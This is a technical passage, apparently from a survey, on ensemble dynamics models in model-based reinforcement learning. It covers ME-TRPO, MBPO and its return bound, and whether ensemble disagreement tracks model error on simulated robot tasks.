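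ME-TRPO alternates between real and imagined experience. It collects 3,000 real time steps with the current policy (6,000 for Humanoid, the most complex robot) and trains each ensemble member until its error on held-out data stops falling. It then generates 50,000 imagined steps and uses them to update the policy. It repeats the generation and update until a stopping rule is met, then returns to the real environment.

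ME-TRPO updates the policy with trust region policy optimization (TRPO), a model-free method that limits how far each update can change the policy's action probabilities. TRPO uses the ensemble only as a simulator. An older approach differentiates through every step of the rollout to compute how a small change in the policy would change the return. This requires accurate model derivatives, but the model is trained only to make accurate predictions. Kurutach and colleagues found this approach less stable than TRPO.

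At each imagined step, ME-TRPO picks a random ensemble member to predict the next state. Kurutach and colleagues compared this with other ways of using five members. With the mean or median prediction, the policy still overfit, and its performance on Half Cheetah fell late in training. Keeping one member for a whole rollout also let the policy overfit to one or more members. Picking a random member at each step was the most robust across the tasks. Drawing the next state from a normal distribution fitted to the five predictions also preserved some uncertainty.

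Averaging the members' predictions usually gives the policy a slightly more accurate simulator than a single member does, but that simulator is still fixed, so the policy can learn to exploit its errors. Sampling members at random makes the predictions vary wherever the members disagree, so behavior that works only under one member's predictions often fails.

Later evidence on switching members is mixed. *Learning a model is paramount for sample efficiency in reinforcement learning control* (2023) found no significant difference between switching at each step and keeping one member per rollout, on a problem governed by partial differential equations. But its policy learns from a store of rollouts from many members, which may have the same effect as switching. Keeping one member takes less computation in this case, because the models have an internal memory and switching requires running every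 member at every step to keep the memories up to date. In *Model-based deep reinforcement learning for accelerated learning from flow simulations* (2024), most rollouts switch members at random, but each member also produces one rollout by itself.

ME-TRPO's stopping rule is the one place in the three algorithms where the members get a vote. After every five policy updates, the agent estimates the return of the new policy in each member separately and computes the share of members in which it has improved:

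$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathbb{1}\big[\hat J_k(\pi_{\text{new}}) > \hat J_k(\pi_{\text{old}})\big].$$

Here $\hat J_k$ is the predicted return in member $k$, and the bracket is 1 if the comparison is true and 0 otherwise. Training continues while the share is above 70%, so with five members, at least four must predict an improvement. If the share is too low, the agent allows more updates in case the policy recovers, and stops after 25 without success.

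This rule checks agreement only coarsely, because it counts how many members predict an improvement and ignores how large the improvement is. The members are also the models that the policy has just trained on. Kurutach and colleagues reject validation with a single model because a model tends to make consistent mistakes, and the same objection applies to any mistake that all the members share.

The ME-TRPO paper also tested a perfect check, which stopped training according to the policy's real return. Surprisingly, this wasn't the best option, which the paper attributes to the check being too cautious. It left less room for exploration, and the resulting data trained a poor dynamics model. Better error detection therefore doesn't always make an online agent learn faster. Stopping after a fixed number of updates also worked well, but only when the designer chose the right number.

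ME-TRPO matched leading model-free methods with about a hundredth of the data on six simulated robots in MuJoCo (Swimmer, Snake, Hopper, Half Cheetah, Ant and Humanoid). But its trials lasted only 100 or 200 steps, while the standard versions of these benchmarks last 1,000. *When to Trust Your Model* attributes such shortening to the difficulty of long rollouts. ME-TRPO also needed a lot of computation. The Ant and Humanoid runs each took over 100 hours on one graphics processor, and most of the run time went into training the ensemble.

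### MBPO

MBPO (model-based policy optimization), the 2019 algorithm from *When to Trust Your Model*, starts its rollouts from states the agent has visited in the real environment, at any point in a trial, and runs them for only a few steps. ME-TRPO simulates each trial from its beginning, so a longer task needs a longer rollout. With MBPO, thousands of these branched rollouts can cover a 1,000-step task even if each one lasts a single step.

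For each real time step, the agent does the following:

1. It acts in the environment and stores the result.
2. It picks 400 stored states at random and runs a rollout of $k$ steps from each, using its current policy and the ensemble.
3. It adds the imagined steps to a second store and makes 20 to 40 policy updates from them.

It also retrains the ensemble at regular intervals. The policy updates use SAC, which trains one network to estimate the value of each action and another to make high-value actions more likely while keeping some randomness. A model-free method would usually become unstable with so many updates per real step, but the large supply of imagined data reduces the risk of overfitting. *On Effective Scheduling of Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes a variation on step 3 in which each training batch mixes real and imagined data in a set ratio.

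MBPO's ensemble has seven bootstrapped Gaussian networks like those in PETS, except that they also predict the reward. At each imagined step, the agent picks a member at random and samples the next state from its prediction. The MBPO paper describes picking from all the members, but in practice the agent usually picks only from the "elites", the members with the lowest error on held-out data. Pacchiano, Ball and colleagues (2020) point out in *Towards Tractable Optimism in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* that this is an undocumented feature of MBPO. A common choice is seven members and five elites, as in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023), which ranks the members on 1,000 held-out transitions.

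Choosing elites removes the worst members, which are also the ones a policy is most likely to exploit. Pacchiano and colleagues found that an agent that is deliberately optimistic about uncertain outcomes can fixate on the least accurate models. But the held-out transitions used to rank members come from the same states as the training data, so a member can rank first and still be badly wrong in states that only the new policy reaches.

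In MBPO, the designer fixes the rollout length $k$ in advance, without using the ensemble members' predictions. On Hopper, $k$ stays at 1 for the first 20 epochs, then rises linearly to 15 by epoch 100. On Half Cheetah, it stays at 1 throughout. Frauenknecht and colleagues criticise basing the schedule on training time, arguing that a model doesn't become accurate everywhere at once. Later agents stop rollouts where disagreement is high.

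### MBPO's return bound

*When to Trust Your Model* supports short rollouts with a lower bound on the real return of a new policy $\pi$:

$$J(\pi) \ge J_{\text{branch}}(\pi) - 2r_{\max}\left[\frac{\gamma^{k+1}\varepsilon_\pi}{(1-\gamma)^2}+\frac{\gamma^k\varepsilon_\pi}{1-\gamma}+\frac{k\,\varepsilon_{m'}}{1-\gamma}\right].$$

- $J(\pi)$ is the policy's return in the real environment.
- $J_{\text{branch}}(\pi)$ is the return in a mixed process, where the old policy acts in the real environment up to some point, and the new policy then acts in the model for $k$ steps.
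- $r_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward for one step, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor.
- $\varepsilon_\pi$ measures how much the policy has changed. It is the total variation distance between the old and new policies' action probabilities, in the state where they differ most.
- $\varepsilon_{m'}$ is the model's average error in the states that the new policy visits, also in total variation distance, at the time step where this average is highest.

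The first two terms in the bracket account for the error from starting rollouts in states the old policy visited, since the new policy might go elsewhere. These terms shrink as $k$ grows, because a longer rollout gives the new policy more time to reach the states it would normally visit. The third term accounts for the model's error and grows with every imagined step.

A little algebra shows how the two costs trade off. The first two terms add up to $\gamma^k\varepsilon_\pi/(1-\gamma)^2$. Adding one more step to a rollout of length $k$ reduces this by $\gamma^k\varepsilon_\pi/(1-\gamma)$ and raises the third term by $\varepsilon_{m'}/(1-\gamma)$. So a longer rollout improves the bound as long as

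$$\gamma^k\varepsilon_\pi > \varepsilon_{m'}.$$

At $k=0$, this means the model is worth using only if its error is smaller than the change in the policy. If $\gamma = 0.99$, $\varepsilon_\pi = 0.1$ and $\varepsilon_{m'} = 0.05$, the best rollout length is 69 steps. If the model error is above 0.1, it is zero.

The bound is also loose. At 69 steps, it allows the real return to fall short of the branched return by about $1{,}690\,r_{\max}$, but no policy can earn more than $100\,r_{\max}$ in total, so the bound guarantees nothing at that length. It is useful for showing which quantities favor longer or shorter rollouts, but much less useful for choosing a specific length.

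The comparison with full-length rollouts is more robust because it depends on how the penalty for model error scales. In the paper's bound for a policy that trains entirely inside the model, the model's error is multiplied by $2\gamma r_{\max}/(1-\gamma)^2$, or $19{,}800\,r_{\max}$ when $\gamma = 0.99$. A one-step branched rollout reduces this coefficient to $200\,r_{\max}$.

The agent doesn't know $\varepsilon_{m'}$. Held-out data only gives an estimate of $\varepsilon_m$, the model's error in the states that the old policy visited. A cautious version of the bound, which doesn't assume that the model generalises well, replaces $\varepsilon_{m'}$ with $\varepsilon_m + 2\varepsilon_\pi$. Each extra rollout step then raises the model-error term by at least $2\varepsilon_\pi/(1-\gamma)$ and lowers the other terms by at most $\varepsilon_\pi/(1-\gamma)$. By this bound, the best rollout length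 is always zero, which means not using the model at all.

The paper escapes this conclusion by measuring generalisation. It trains a model on data from one policy, continues to optimise the policy without retraining the model, and tracks the model's error along the way. The error grows as the policy changes, but more slowly when the model has more training data. This justifies replacing the pessimistic factor of 2 with a measured slope:

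$$\varepsilon_{m'} \approx \varepsilon_m + \varepsilon_\pi\,\frac{d\varepsilon_{m'}}{d\varepsilon_\pi}.$$

If the slope is below 1 and the model is accurate enough on the old data, the best rollout length is above zero. The measurements support this reasoning only loosely, because they compare the model's training loss with the KL divergence between policies, while the bound uses total variation distance for both model error and policy change. The measured slope therefore can't be used directly in the formula.

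This argument uses $\varepsilon_{m'}$, the model's true error in the states that the new policy visits, and not ensemble disagreement. Disagreement would ideally estimate this error. MBPO's ensemble could supply such an estimate, but MBPO uses a preset schedule instead.

### MBPO's results

In 2019, MBPO's performance on Ant after 300,000 steps matched SAC's after 3 million. The comparison averaged five runs on the standard 1,000-step version of the task. MBPO learned Hopper in the equivalent of 14 minutes of real time and Walker2d, a simulated two-legged walker, in 40 minutes. The paper also tested plain SAC on Hopper with a similarly high number of policy updates per real step. SAC learned only slightly faster, so the imagined data contributed something that extra updates alone could not.

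Much of the benefit on Hopper remained when every rollout lasted a single step. Predicted returns also tended to be lower than real returns across the tasks, whereas model exploitation would make them higher. These results therefore make it hard to tell how much the ensemble contributed. Comparisons with a single model test this more directly.

MBPO's gains also depend on the benchmark. *Stealing That Free Lunch* (2024) ran it on 15 tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, another collection of simulated robots, with the same settings and model structure that had worked before. MBPO learned as fast as SAC on some tasks, more slowly on others, and failed to improve the policy at all on six. MBPO without its imagined data is SAC, so the paper attributes the failures to the updates on imagined data. These failures occurred even though MBPO generates that data with an ensemble whose members it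 selects at random.

### What averaging does to the best of 100 plans

PETS averages predicted rewards over particles. ME-TRPO and MBPO sample ensemble members instead, but a policy trained on many such rollouts maximises its average return over them, which has a similar effect. All three methods are risk-neutral. A plan for which all five members predict a return of 6 scores the same as a plan whose predictions range from 0 to 12 with an average of 6.

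Disagreement about the next state can still change the average reward. It acts as an accidental penalty when the agent has to hit a narrow target and as an accidental bonus when the agent needs a lucky outcome. Suppose the five members predict that a cart will stop at 0.9, 0.95, 1.0, 1.05 and 1.1 metres. If the agent earns 1 for stopping within 6 centimetres of the 1-metre mark, three members predict success, so the plan's average reward is 0.6. It would be 1 if all five had predicted 1.0 metres. If the agent instead earns 1 for passing 1.08 metres, disagreement raises the average from 0 to 0.2. If the reward is the distance travelled, the average is 1.0 with or without disagreement.

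The more general benefit of averaging is that it makes the errors smaller. Recall the planner that chooses among 100 plans, all worth 0, using predictions with errors of standard deviation 1. With one model, the winning plan has an expected error of about 2.5. Now suppose that the agent averages $N$ members, each with errors of the same size, and that the errors of any two members on the same plan have a correlation of $\rho$. The average has an error with standard deviation

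$$\sqrt{\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{N}}.$$

Multiplying this by 2.5 gives the expected error of the winning plan:

| Members | Independent errors | Errors correlated at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 1.1 | 1.9 |
| 20 | 0.6 | 1.8 |
| No limit | 0 | 1.8 |

Five members with independent errors remove more than half of the overestimate. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, they remove less than a quarter, and adding members hardly helps because they all share the remaining error. Members trained on the same data with the same architecture are likely to have correlated errors, so the right-hand column is probably more realistic, though the true correlation will vary by task.

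The agent gets this improvement without computing disagreement, which would add nothing here. When the errors are normally distributed and equally large for every plan, a plan's average error is statistically independent of the spread of its predictions, so the plans with the widest spread are no more overrated than the others. Disagreement becomes useful only when some plans have larger errors than others, for example when a few lead into unfamiliar states.

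### Two ways a plain average can fail

Suppose that the agent can choose a safe plan worth 6, and every member predicts its value correctly. It also has a risky plan that is truly worth 2. Four members predict 2 for the risky plan, but the fifth wrongly predicts 40. The average is

$$\frac{40+2+2+2+2}{5} = 9.6,$$

so the agent picks the risky plan and earns 2 instead of 6. One optimistic member has outvoted four correct ones. With 20 particles in PETS, four for each member, TS∞ gives this same score of 9.6. CEM can then make matters worse, because it samples more sequences that resemble the one with the inflated score.

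The members clearly disagree here, and many simple rules would take that into account. The median prediction for the risky plan is 2. The standard deviation is 15.2, so subtracting even a quarter of it lowers the plan's score to 5.8, just below the safe plan. ME-TRPO's stopping rule would also trigger if the safe plan were the old policy and the risky plan the new one, because only one member in five predicts an improvement, far below the 70% threshold. But the rule only ends the current round of training, and the published pseudocode has no step that restores the old policy.

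Switching members at random has a less predictable effect on this failure. If the policy needs the optimistic member for three steps in a row to reach the imaginary reward, it succeeds in only 0.8% of attempts, against 20% when one member controls the whole rollout. But if the policy needs that member for only one step, and can wait in the right state until it is chosen, switching helps the policy reach the reward, because the optimistic member has an 89% chance of being chosen at least once in ten steps.

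The second failure is worse. The risky plan is again worth 2, but all five members predict 10. The average and median are both 10, so the risky plan easily beats the safe one. The change is an improvement under every member's predictions, and switching between members makes no difference. The standard deviation is zero, so no penalty on disagreement would make the agent choose the safe plan.

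## Do ensembles help because they detect errors?

Agents with an ensemble often earn higher returns than agents with a single dynamics model. Error detection is unlikely to explain much of this gain in PETS, ME-TRPO and MBPO, because they barely use disagreement. People usually attribute the gain to error detection because an agent can use disagreement to detect model errors.

At least three things other than error detection could explain why agents with ensembles perform better. Averaging several members can make predictions more accurate. Picking members at random varies the rollouts, which makes it harder for the policy or value function to fit one model's quirks. And agents with ensembles often use short rollouts, which would help with any model.

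### What each explanation predicts

| Explanation | Effect of switching to one model | Effect of adding members |
|---|---|---|
| More accurate mean | Lower return, unless the one model is equally accurate | Helps until shared error dominates |
| Varied rollouts | Lower return, unless something else regularises the policy or value function | Helps while new members add variety |
| Shorter rollouts | Little change at the same rollout length | Little change |
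| Error detection | Lower return, unless the model has another measure of its error | Helps if disagreement then follows error more closely |

Removing the ensemble lowers the return under three of the four explanations, so that experiment alone does little to distinguish them. It's more informative to keep the ensemble but ignore its disagreement, or to remove it and restore only one of its effects.

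Network size may also matter. Kaur (2025), in *Entropy-Regularized Gradient Estimators for Approximate Bayesian Inference*, cites evidence that ensemble members become more alike as networks grow, which would weaken any benefit that depends on differences between them.

### PETS and ME-TRPO

Chua and colleagues compared four kinds of model on the four PETS tasks: a single deterministic network, a single network that also predicts a variance, and a five-member ensemble of each. The ensemble of variance-predicting networks did best on every task except pole balancing, and the single deterministic network did worst overall. The single variance-predicting network did slightly better than the deterministic ensemble. So predicting a variance, which needs only one network, helped about as much as using five networks.

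Chua and colleagues found little difference when PETS planned with only the ensemble's mean prediction, ignoring disagreement. This suggests that the ensemble helped mostly by improving the predictions.

The PETS experiments with random noise added to the robot's actions were an exception. On the pole-balancing task, with noise at 10% of the action range, the agent generally had to carry uncertainty through its predictions to perform consistently. But this noise is aleatoric, so the result is weak evidence that disagreement was useful. All the PETS experiments used five ensemble members, so they don't show how the benefit changes with ensemble size.

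The ME-TRPO results are harder to interpret. Kurutach and colleagues found that a basic single-model algorithm was highly unstable on the more difficult tasks. But ME-TRPO adds TRPO and the stopping rule as well as the ensemble, so the difference in return reflects all three changes. Their explanation is closest to the one about varied rollouts, because they describe the ensemble as regularisation that forces the policy to perform well across many possible futures.

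### Short rollouts explain part of MBPO's success

*Stealing That Free Lunch* re-ran MBPO with every rollout limited to one step. On six simulated robot tasks from OpenAI Gym, the benchmark that made MBPO well known, this version learned as quickly as the original with longer rollouts. It also beat or matched SAC with the same settings. The results are averages over six runs per task.

So MBPO doesn't need long rollouts on these tasks, and a warning about when to stop a rollout is of little use when every rollout is one step long. But short rollouts can't explain a difference between two agents that both use one-step rollouts. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2023) found such a difference in *Is Model Ensemble Necessary?* They fixed the rollout length at one and compared the same four kinds of model as in the PETS experiment, with seven members in each ensemble. On Humanoid, the ensemble of variance-predicting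 networks did much better than the single deterministic model, averaged over eight runs.

### Replacing the ensemble with a smoother value function

Zheng and colleagues argue that the ensemble helps by making the value function smoother. The value function $V(s)$ estimates the return from state $s$ onwards, and MBPO trains it on imagined next states. Suppose that $V$ changes by at most $L$ for each unit of distance between states. This limit is its Lipschitz constant. If the model's predicted next state is wrong by a distance $e$, the training target for the value function is wrong by at most

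$$\gamma L e.$$

With $\gamma$ close to 1, a one-centimetre error changes the target by at most 0.1 if $L$ is 10 per metre, but by up to 100 if $L$ is 10,000 per metre. An ensemble's predictions are spread over nearby states, so the value function fits an average over them and can't follow every sharp jump.

On Humanoid, the ensemble and the single deterministic model had similar squared errors in their predicted states. But with the ensemble, the value function had a much smaller upper bound on $L$, and the model had a much smaller value-aware error. This is the squared difference between the value expected under the model and under the real environment:

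$$\gamma^2\Big(\mathbb{E}[V(s'_{\text{real}})]-\mathbb{E}[V(s'_{\text{model}})]\Big)^2.$$

The ensemble's mean prediction could still be more accurate than a single model's, given these measurements. The paper computes squared error from next states sampled from the model, so the ensemble's error includes the spread from its members' disagreement and predicted noise. If that error equals a single deterministic model's, the ensemble's mean must be closer to the true next state.

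Averaging the members' values also lowers the value-aware error, without smoothing the value function. Suppose a robot's foot lands at 0.99 metres, and $V$ is 100 beyond the 1-metre mark and 0 before it. Five members predict 0.97, 0.98, 0.99, 1.01 and 1.02. Ignoring $\gamma$, a randomly chosen member has an average squared value error of 4,000, because two of the five are wrong by 100. The average value over all five is 40, which gives a squared error of 1,600.

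Zheng and colleagues tested their explanation more directly by removing the ensemble and smoothing the value function another way. For each state in a training batch, their method searches for a nearby state, within 0.1 in every coordinate, where the estimated value changes a lot, and penalises that change. A single deterministic model with this penalty matched or beat the ensemble on Walker, Humanoid, Ant, Hopper and Half Cheetah, again with eight runs per task. On Humanoid, it reached the ensemble's final return with about 60% as many steps in the real environment. It also took less computation than the ensemble. Training for 200,000 steps on Ant took 48 hours with the penalty, 62 with the ensemble and 34 with a single model without the penalty.

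This is strong evidence that an agent can get MBPO's usual returns without disagreement. It's weaker evidence about why the ensemble worked, since a different remedy can produce the same return. Several details complicate the smoothing explanation:

- **Random noise helped much less.** On Walker, perturbing the states at random, without searching for the worst change, was only slightly better than using the single model alone. If variation were enough by itself, this should have recovered more of the gain.
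- **Smoothing everywhere often failed.** Spectral normalisation limits how far each layer of the value network can stretch its input, so it limits $L$ across all states. It added little on Humanoid, Ant and Walker. The value function probably needs some steep regions to represent these tasks.
- **The penalty also helped SAC.** SAC has no dynamics model, so this part of the gain can't come from limiting model errors. But it was small compared with the gain in MBPO.
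- **The strength of the penalty was tuned.** Zheng and colleagues tried three strengths and used the best for each task, which may have favoured their method over the standard ensemble.

Their theory also has limited reach. For a simplified algorithm with plenty of data and many updates, it bounds the average error in the final value estimates by

$$\frac{2\gamma C}{(1-\gamma)^2}\left(\delta + 4\epsilon^2L^2\right).$$

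Here $\delta$ is the largest error in fitting the value function, and $\epsilon$ bounds the average prediction error of the best available model. Lowering $L$ reduces the second term but can raise $\delta$, because a very smooth function can't fit values that change steeply between states. In a test on an inverted pendulum, the agent did best with $L$ between 1,000 and 4,000.

The constant $C$ accounts for differences between the states in the data and the states that policies visit, but disagreement is supposed to handle those differences. The proof also treats a small average error as if it made individual predictions accurate to within $2\epsilon$. This leaves out the rare, large errors that an optimiser is most likely to exploit.

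One-step rollouts are also an easy case for a single model, because they start from real stored states and only the action may be new. A planner that looks many steps ahead can move much further from the data. Smoothing the value function won't help an agent like PETS, which doesn't have one. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that dropping the ensemble also removes the uncertainty estimate that other methods need.

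### An ensemble can fail on familiar data

MBPO's failures on the DeepMind Control Suite are a harder test of all these explanations. *Stealing That Free Lunch* measured the model's error on the agent's stored data, as a percentage of the size of the true next observation and reward. The error settled well below 25% on the six Gym tasks, but above 25% on the Control Suite tasks where MBPO failed. On the Hopper tasks among them, it settled above 100%, which is worse than always predicting zero.

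The paper tested 93 ensemble settings on the Control Suite task hopper-stand, with three runs each, and none learned consistently. The settings varied the size of the networks, how often they trained, and whether rollouts used one, three or five elite members. The best run briefly reached a return of 93 before collapsing, while SAC averaged 300 after the same 50,000 steps.

Barkley and Fridovich-Keil (2025), in *A Forensic Analysis of Synthetic Data in RL*, traced many of these failures to two choices in how MBPO trains its model:

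1. **Each network predicts the state change and the reward together, without rescaling them.** If the state terms dominate the training loss, the network has little incentive to predict the reward well. On humanoid-stand, the predicted rewards stayed near zero although many real rewards were much higher.
2. **Each network predicts the change in state instead of the next state itself.** On humanoid-stand, this led the networks to predict much more variance, and the imagined data became unreliable.

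The reward error did a lot of damage because imagined data made up 95% of each training batch. If the real reward is 0.8 and the imagined reward is 0, the average reward in the batch is 0.04, so the agent learns to assign a low value to every action.

Barkley and Fridovich-Keil rescaled the states and rewards separately and made the networks predict the next state directly. With both changes, MBPO beat SAC on five of seven tasks where MBPO had failed, over six runs per task, and it kept its performance on Gym. Neither change was enough alone. The ensemble still had seven members, so its size doesn't explain the difference between failure and success.

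Frauenknecht and colleagues' agent and M2AC both use uncertainty to reject unreliable rollouts, but they also failed on humanoid-stand. M2AC filters out the more uncertain rollouts and lowers the predicted rewards of others. Both agents recovered with the same two changes. They probably failed because every ensemble member learns from the same badly scaled targets, so all the members underestimate the reward and their disagreement doesn't reflect the error. But this comparison covers only one task, and Barkley and Fridovich-Keil didn't report how disagreement compared with the reward error.

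The two tasks still unsolved were both Hopper tasks. Their observations include a contact sensor whose reading jumps when the foot touches the ground, and a single normal distribution fits these jumps poorly. Removing the sensor let the repaired MBPO match SAC on hopper-stand, but not on hopper-hop. The poor fit may be another error that ensemble members share, since they all predict the same kind of distribution.

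Two agents that each learn a single latent dynamics model, which predicts in a compact learned representation, show that an ensemble is neither necessary for success nor the sole cause of these failures. *Stealing That Free Lunch* reports that Aligned Latent Models (ALM) did well on Gym but failed on the same six Control Suite tasks as MBPO. The paper credits DreamerV3, which trains its policy in its latent model, with state-of-the-art sample efficiency on the Control Suite. Both agents differ from MBPO in many other ways, so they don't show how adding an ensemble would affect either one.

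### What a higher return can show

An ensemble may increase an agent's return because it is more accurate or smooths the value function, even if its disagreement doesn't indicate where the model is wrong. Disagreement may also identify errors correctly while something else limits the return.

*Stealing That Free Lunch* illustrates the second case with a perfect model. It replaced MBPO's ensemble with the simulator, so there were no model errors left to detect. MBPO then learned on tasks where it had previously failed completely. But on four of six Control Suite tasks, it still didn't consistently learn faster than SAC. On those tasks, even a perfect error detector might not have raised MBPO's return above SAC's.

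A better experiment would remove the information in the disagreement and keep everything else the same. Suppose an agent stops rollouts when disagreement is high, its average rollout length falls from ten steps to four, and its return rises. A second agent should always use four-step rollouts, to test whether shorter rollouts explain the gain. A third should stop the same number of rollouts at each step as the first, but choose them at random. If the first agent beats both, its disagreement helps it choose which rollouts to stop.

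Even then, disagreement might be high in states where the value function is poorly trained but the dynamics model is accurate. Checking whether disagreement indicates model errors requires taking the same actions in the real environment and comparing the outcomes with the predictions.

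## Does disagreement track error in models of physical state?

When a dynamics model predicts physical quantities such as joint angles and velocities, ensemble disagreement is usually a fairly good guide to which predictions have the largest errors, but a much worse guide to how large those errors are. Most of the evidence comes from models trained on fixed datasets.

### Replaying imagined steps

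A physics simulator allows a direct test. The experimenter takes a state and action from an imagined rollout, sets the simulator to that state, applies the action, and compares the simulator's next state with the model's prediction. The distance between the two states is the true model error for that step. Repeating this over many rollouts gives thousands of steps with both a disagreement value and a true error.

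Lu and colleagues ran this test in MuJoCo, which has a command for setting the state. The command needs a displacement value that the model doesn't predict, so they set it to zero and found that this didn't affect the simulated dynamics. They clipped each imagined coordinate to between -10 and 10 because the simulator couldn't process extremely large values. The simulator accepted almost all other states, including ones that the real task might never allow.

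The test is impractical on a physical robot, since nobody can put a running machine into an exact imagined posture and speed. Researchers with only recorded data instead start the model from a recorded state, feed it the recorded actions, and compare its predictions many steps later with the recording.

The two tests measure different errors. Suppose a model places a cart 10 centimetres too far forward on the first step, then predicts every later movement perfectly. The replay test restarts the simulator from each imagined state, so it measures an error of 10 centimetres on the first step and zero afterwards. The comparison with the recording gives an error of 10 centimetres at every step. An agent therefore needs the replay error to decide whether to trust the next imagined step, and the comparison with the recording to judge how far a whole rollout has drifted.

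### Ranking errors and sizing them

Rank correlation measures how closely the ranking of predictions by disagreement matches their ranking by error. It is 1 if the two rankings match exactly and 0 if they are unrelated. Multiplying every disagreement by ten doesn't change it, which is one reason Lu and colleagues prefer it for comparing measures with very different scales.

Coverage measures whether the predicted uncertainties are the right size. If a model outputs a standard deviation for each prediction, and its errors are normally distributed with that standard deviation, 68% of the errors will be smaller than one standard deviation and 95% will be smaller than two. If the model's standard deviations are all ten times too small, one-sigma coverage falls to 8%, although the ranking of predictions by uncertainty is unaffected.

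The opposite failure is also possible. Suppose half of a model's predictions have errors with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the other half have errors with a standard deviation of 2.1. If the model assigns a standard deviation of 1 to every prediction, it has the correct one-sigma coverage of 68%, but its uncertainty estimates can't be used to identify the worse predictions.

As in Young's linear models, sorting predictions by error only requires disagreement to rank them correctly, but using a fixed threshold also requires disagreement to have the right magnitude. An agent that subtracts weighted disagreement from the reward needs more than a correct ranking, but tuning the weight can correct a constant error in scale.

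### Six measures on two simulated robots

Lu and colleagues trained ensembles of seven networks on fixed Half Cheetah and Hopper datasets from D4RL, a public collection of data collected with policies that range from random to expert. They compared six measures of uncertainty with the squared error of the predicted next state.

In the first test, they trained an ensemble on one dataset and measured its errors on the same robot's other datasets, which different policies had collected. The second test was closer to what an optimiser does. They trained a set of policies inside the model with no penalty for uncertainty, ran them in the model and in the real environment, and kept the five whose returns the model overestimated most. They then replayed these policies' imagined rollouts in the simulator.

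The table shows the rank correlations, averaged over the datasets and 12 random seeds:

| Measure | Half Cheetah, other datasets | Half Cheetah, exploiting policies | Hopper, other datasets | Hopper, exploiting policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble standard deviation | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Ensemble variance | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Largest pairwise difference | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
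| Largest predicted noise | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Variance of log-likelihoods | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.50 |
| Leave-one-out KL divergence | 0.03 | -0.02 | 0.11 | 0.22 |

The largest predicted noise comes from MOPO and the largest pairwise difference from MOReL, two agents that learn from fixed datasets.

If disagreement and error follow a joint normal distribution after suitable rescaling, a rank correlation of 0.82 means that in about 81% of randomly chosen pairs of predictions, the one with more disagreement also has the larger error. At a rank correlation of 0.61, this falls to about 72%, compared with 50% for guessing.

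The fall in correlation on Half Cheetah matters most, because an agent needs to detect the errors its policy exploits. The correlation may have fallen because training on several members discourages a policy from exploiting one member's errors but not the errors they share, which disagreement can't reveal. This explanation is incomplete at best, because the same argument applies to Hopper, where the correlation didn't fall.

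The second test could also be too easy, because its policies trained without a penalty for disagreement and so had no reason to avoid it. A policy trained with the penalty has an incentive to find errors on which the members agree, so disagreement might track its errors less well than the 0.61 measured in this test.

### Disagreement is not the whole signal

The measure that did best, which Lu and colleagues call the ensemble standard deviation, combines disagreement with the noise that each member predicts, because it is the square root of the mixture's total variance. The largest pairwise difference includes only disagreement, and its rank correlations are 0.02 to 0.04 lower. The largest predicted noise includes no disagreement, but it does almost as well as the pairwise difference.

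Randomness in the environment can't explain this, because these simulated robots have none. Benechehab, Thomas and Kégl (2024) point out in *Deep Autoregressive Density Nets vs Neural Ensembles for Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning* that all error in a deterministic environment is epistemic, coming partly from a lack of data and partly from the model's inability to represent the true dynamics. A network's predicted noise can therefore reflect its systematic errors, as it did in Abbas and colleagues' tests of much smaller networks, where combined variance also tracked error best.

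Benechehab and colleagues replace the ensemble with a single model that predicts the coordinates of the next state one at a time, each conditional on the ones before. This helps when coordinates depend on each other, as the sine and cosine of one angle do. On D4RL, an agent that subtracts the model's uncertainty from the reward got better returns with the single model than with ensembles. They conclude that calibration over a single step is important for the agent's final performance. So an agent can get a useful error signal without ensemble disagreement, at least in a deterministic environment.

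The two measures at the bottom of the table depend on the exact shape of each member's predicted distribution. Lu and colleagues suspect this makes them too sensitive to mistakes in the predicted variances. They also suggest that the leave-one-out divergence, which comes from the online agent M2AC, works less well with the larger amounts of data in their tests. It may therefore do better early in online learning than it does in the table.

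A newer comparison, *MetaKoopman* (2026), tested an ensemble of ordinary networks on data from a truck, a simulated four-legged Ant with disabled joints, and Half Cheetah on a slope. Across 100,000 random states per dataset, the Pearson correlation between the ensemble's uncertainty and squared error was between 0.58 and 0.63. This is close to the 0.52 to 0.64 that Lu and colleagues found for the ensemble standard deviation. The paper's own Bayesian method scored 0.68 to 0.72. Correlation doesn't measure calibration, since it would be the same if every uncertainty were a hundred times too small, although the paper takes its method's scores as evidence of good calibration.

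### Spikes, and states far from the data

In Lu and colleagues' rollouts, the median error grows with the number of imagined steps, but the error within a single rollout tends to spike and then fall again. A rollout may therefore still be useful after a bad step.

Lu and colleagues tested how well each measure detects these spikes by labelling the steps with the largest errors and using the measure to flag them. For the worst 1% of steps, the ensemble standard deviation had an area under the curve of 0.93, which means it was higher on a randomly chosen spike than on a randomly chosen ordinary step 93% of the time. But ordinary steps outnumber spikes by 99 to 1, so even a low false-alarm rate produces many false alarms. The average precision, which is the share of flagged steps that are spikes averaged over different thresholds, was only 0.25, compared with 0.01 for random flagging. An agent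 that discards every flagged step would therefore lose a lot of accurate data along with the spikes.

The same measures were worse at detecting distance from the training data. For each imagined state and action, Lu and colleagues measured the distance to the closest recorded pair. The ensemble standard deviation had an area under the curve of 0.90 for detecting the 10% of steps with the largest errors, but only 0.79 for detecting the 10% farthest from the data. Some states far from the data had low estimated uncertainty.

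This can be a strength. In one Hopper rollout, the model predicted accurately at a point far from its data and made a large error at another point close to its data. The ensemble in Young's linear example is also accurate far from its data, with no spread and no error at the query $(5,0)$. An agent that only stayed close to its data would reject accurate predictions like these and still accept some bad ones.

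But ensemble members can also agree on a wrong prediction far from the data. Lu and colleagues mention a known weakness of neural networks, which can give inputs that are far apart almost the same internal representation. If every member represents an unfamiliar posture like a familiar one, they will all confidently predict the familiar outcome. The high correlations on Half Cheetah and Hopper show that this problem didn't dominate there. In a model that predicts in a latent space, *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026) found a rank correlation of 0.678 when the actions were like those in the task, but only 0.027 when they were random.

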